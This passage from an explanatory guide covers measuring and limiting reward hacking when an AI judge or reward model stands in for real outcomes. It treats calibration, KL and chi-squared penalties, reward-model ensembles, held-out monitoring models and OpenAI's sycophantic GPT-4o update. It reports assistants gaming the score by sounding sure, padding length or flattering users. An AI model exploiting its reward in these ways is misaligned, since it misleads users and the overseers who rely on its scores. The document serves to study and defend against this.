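The company should first check whether its sample is representative, because an unrepresentative sample distorts every later check. If the weights are too uneven to trust, it can collect more follow-ups from the groups that have few, limit its claims to the groups it has covered well, or report a range of possible values.

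For recalibration, take the earlier judge whose 90% predictions came true only 70% of the time, while its 60% predictions were accurate. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

With a = 1.47 and b = −0.48, the curve matches both results and converts a score of 75% to about 65%. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. It can follow any rising shape but needs more labelled cases. It can also give different scores the same corrected value, so the company should keep the original scores for choosing among drafts.

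When the relationship itself is unstable, the company can only be honest about the uncertainty. Suppose each extra judge point has meant half a follow-up point in past experiments, and new instructions raise the judge's average by 4 points with a standard error of 1. The 95% interval for the gain in follow-up scores is

2 ± 1.96 × √(0.5² × 1² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects around the line. If τ is zero, the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.0. If τ is 1.5, it runs from −1.1 to 5.1, and the judge can't show whether the change helps. With fewer than about 30 past experiments, this formula gives intervals that are too narrow, so Darmon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole experiments.

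Sometimes no candidate proxy is good enough. Meta rejected every candidate in two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe. One of these rejections kept the company from using an ad personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

### When a correction adds error

The map tells the company to leave an unbiased score alone because every correction has an error of its own. Darmon and colleagues' rule that prediction-powered inference helps only when the bias is large enough comes from comparing two expected squared errors for the monthly estimate:

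without the correction: bias² + s²/N

with the correction: σ²/n + s²/N

Here s is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, N the number of conversations it scored, σ the standard deviation of the differences between follow-up and judge scores, and n the number of follow-ups. The correction removes the bias but adds σ²/n, the uncertainty about how large the bias is. With s = 10, N = 10,000 and σ = 17.5, the typical errors (the square roots of those sums) are:

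| Judge's true bias | No correction | Corrected with 50 follow-ups | Corrected with 400 follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 point | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 15 points | 15.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

If the bias is 1 point, correcting with 50 follow-ups makes the estimate worse, while correcting with 400 makes it slightly better.

The company doesn't know the true bias, so it might decide to correct only when its 50 follow-ups show a bias above 2.5 points. If there is no bias, this rule lowers the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.2 points, because the company still corrects whenever chance makes the bias look that large. If the true bias is 3.7 points, the rule raises the typical error to 2.8, because the company sometimes leaves a real bias in place. Several earlier months of follow-ups would be a better reason to skip the correction.

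When the company chooses between two sets of instructions, however, a bias common to both cancels. Estimating each version's bias from 50 follow-ups and subtracting it would add a standard error of 17.5 × √(2/50), or 3.5 points, to the comparison. That is nearly as large as the four-point gain the company hopes to detect, so the correction is worth making only if the new instructions may have changed the bias a lot.

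### Limiting the optimisation pressure

These corrections assume that future answers will have the same errors as the ones the company checked. Optimising for the score breaks that assumption, because the assistant can still earn more points by sounding sure even if the company subtracts 15 points from every score.

The simplest remedy is to apply less pressure. The company can draw a pressure curve, find where the experts' scores peak, and keep the number of drafts or training steps below that point. It needs the experts' scores because, as Wahi points out, a company that waits for the judge's scores to level off may stop too late.

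Limiting KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee about how much optimisation can change the judge's average error. If the errors always lie within a range of width M, the average can change by at most M × √(KL/2). For errors between −20 and +20 points, M is 40. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the average error can grow by no more than 4 points. At 1.8 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, the limit is 38 points, nearly the full width of the range.

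Whether a limit helps also depends on which outputs the proxy gets wrong. Wahi worked through an example with five possible outputs and two proxies, where the starting system's average true reward is 0.31. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. Best-of-n with eight drafts raises the true reward to 0.68, but more drafts lower it towards 0.10, so a cap of eight would keep the whole gain. The second proxy overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, so even choosing between two drafts does harm, and only a cap of one draft would prevent it.

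Limits also block good changes, because a KL penalty is the same whether the new behavior is better or worse. When the company rewrites the instructions every week, capping the size of each edit isn't enough. Small edits add up, so it should compare each version with the one from the start of the quarter. If the company knows what the exploit is, it can block it directly, for example by letting the assistant promise a refund only after the account system has issued one.

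### Penalising unfamiliar behavior

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that grows much faster than KL when a system does something it almost never did before. It uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average over the new system's outputs of (new probability / old probability) − 1

If r is the correlation between proxy and outcome under the starting system, and both gains are in standard deviations, they prove that

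outcome gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

This follows from splitting the proxy into r times the outcome plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the outcome under the starting system. The leftover has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the system can raise the leftover's average by at most that standard deviation times √χ², so the rest of the proxy gain must come from the outcome.

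For best-of-n without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With normally distributed scores and r = 0.60, as in the earlier example with 16 drafts, the theorem gives:

| Drafts | χ² | Gain in judge's score | Guaranteed outcome gain | Actual gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

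A negative number means the theorem can't rule out a loss of that size. The company is guaranteed an improvement if it chooses among up to seven drafts, whatever the shape of the judge's errors. With more than seven drafts, it has to rely on measurements.

χ² divergence differs most from KL divergence for rare outputs. The model in the earlier heavy-tailed example, which produced an enormous score once in 100,000 attempts, had a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, but its χ² divergence would be about 100 million.

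Laidlaw and colleagues also propose that the penalty compare how often each system reaches each situation and takes each action there. Developers usually compare only the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes care, a system that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the original under the usual comparison, yet its patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

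In the glucose simulator, the starting system had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. Adding the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the start. The new penalty, which compares situations instead of actions, gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. It also helped in the simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and a small grid world.

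The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In the language-model experiment, the χ² penalty gave a reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, but the KL runs varied by 0.27 between random seeds. In the pandemic simulator, the best result came from a KL penalty on situations. These results also use the best strength of each penalty, which is harder to identify without access to the true reward. For multi-step tasks, the team also has to train a second network alongside the system to tell the new system's behavior from the old.

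### Using several reward models

A team can also make the proxy harder to exploit by scoring each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, scores are in standard deviations:

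| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 2.6, 1.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mean favors B because two reward models like it very much. The other two rules favor A.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model as ground truth and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement between people. With up to 12,500 drafts, the mean overoptimised but neither of the cautious rules did. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and it noticeably lowered the final score.

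Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, mostly on human preferences, starting from five separate pretraining runs. These models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But for summaries and helpful replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

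Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. When these ensembles picked the best of n summaries, their picks beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. They still failed when all the members made the same mistake. For example, training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

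The two studies disagree partly because they used different ground truths. Apart from the random errors, Coste and colleagues' labels came from the same gold model that judged the results, so a bias in human preferences could not show up as a failure. A company that trains on human labels should expect results closer to Eisenstein and colleagues'.

Errors that judges share limit how much averaging more judges' scores can help. In the earlier example, the judge's scores had an error variance of 1,200 and a correlation of 0.50 with single follow-ups. If half of that variance is common to all the available judges, averaging five judges' scores raises the correlation to 0.60, and averaging a thousand raises it to no more than 0.63.

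Ensembles also use more memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes this and proposes a less demanding way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Wahi considers it an open question whether uncertainty estimates are reliable on the outputs that optimisation selects for.

### Retraining the proxy or demoting it

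If the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, the company can label some of those answers and retrain the proxy on them. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models' scores diverged more as training moved the language model away from its starting point, so the old preference data did not determine how to score the new outputs. The support company would naturally start with the top-scoring tenth of conversations, where follow-up results were nine points lower than predicted.

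The retraining data should still include ordinary answers, or the judge may get worse at scoring them. The company also needs fresh follow-ups for the next check, because the ones used for retraining are no longer a holdout. It needs a new pressure curve too, because the retrained judge makes different errors. Follow-ups take thirty days, so each round takes at least that long. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated rounds can leave the evaluator and the model with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

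If every retrained judge soon fails, the company can stop using the judge's score to choose versions and only monitor it. Researchers at Anthropic used a score only for monitoring in 2022, according to Eisenstein and colleagues. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimised a language model against one, and used the other only for measurement. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved further from its starting point. The gap probably understated the problem, because both reward models shared the same pretraining.

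Demoting the proxy removes the pressure to raise it, but the assistant keeps the habits it has already learned, so the company may also have to restore an earlier version. Demotion also makes decisions much slower. Using follow-ups alone, the company needs about 390 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain. At 75 follow-ups a week, comparing two versions would take more than ten weeks.

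### OpenAI's GPT-4o release

OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a vague warning before it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. The update included a reward based on users' ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the flattery.

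The automatic tests that had looked good included tests of behavior, but none tracked sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time. The in-house experts who had doubts did not explicitly report sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

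OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some users. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI published no experiments that separate the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the new reward for thumbs-up ratings. Allowing qualitative evidence to block a launch addresses the failure most directly, though testers will sometimes object to a good update. Measuring the behavior they object to can settle such a dispute. In this case, testers could have given both versions a hundred conversations in which the user was wrong and counted how often each version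 agreed with the user.

In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that users grow tired of, but it could still miss bad advice that keeps pleasing them.

### A decision record

Wahi separates detecting a problem from having the authority to act on it, and a written record can settle both in advance. In the support company's record below, the six-point minimum comes from its past experiments, in which a judge gain of about 5.9 points was the smallest that predicted a real benefit with confidence. The January review can cover only conversations up to 9 December, because later ones won't have had their thirty-day follow-up.

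| Entry | Decision on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proxy and outcome | Current judge and marking guide; thirty-day follow-up score |
| Permitted use | On Fridays, adopt new instructions if they raise the judge's average by at least 6 points. For smaller gains, run a trial with follow-ups. |
| Uses not permitted | Training the assistant on the score; deciding from the score alone whether to release it |
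| Range of scores tested | 50 to 90. Above 90, follow-ups fell well below their predictions. |
| Pressure tested | Twelve weekly rewrites of the instructions; best-of-4 drafts (0.6 nats), with expert scores still rising |
| Next check | 75 follow-ups every week; full review on 8 January 2027 |
| Result that withdraws the proxy | The running total of weekly shortfalls exceeds 10 points, and regrading old conversations shows that the judge itself has not changed |
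| Action on withdrawal | The head of support restores the quarter's starting version, and the team chooses by expert review until a new judge passes the same checks |
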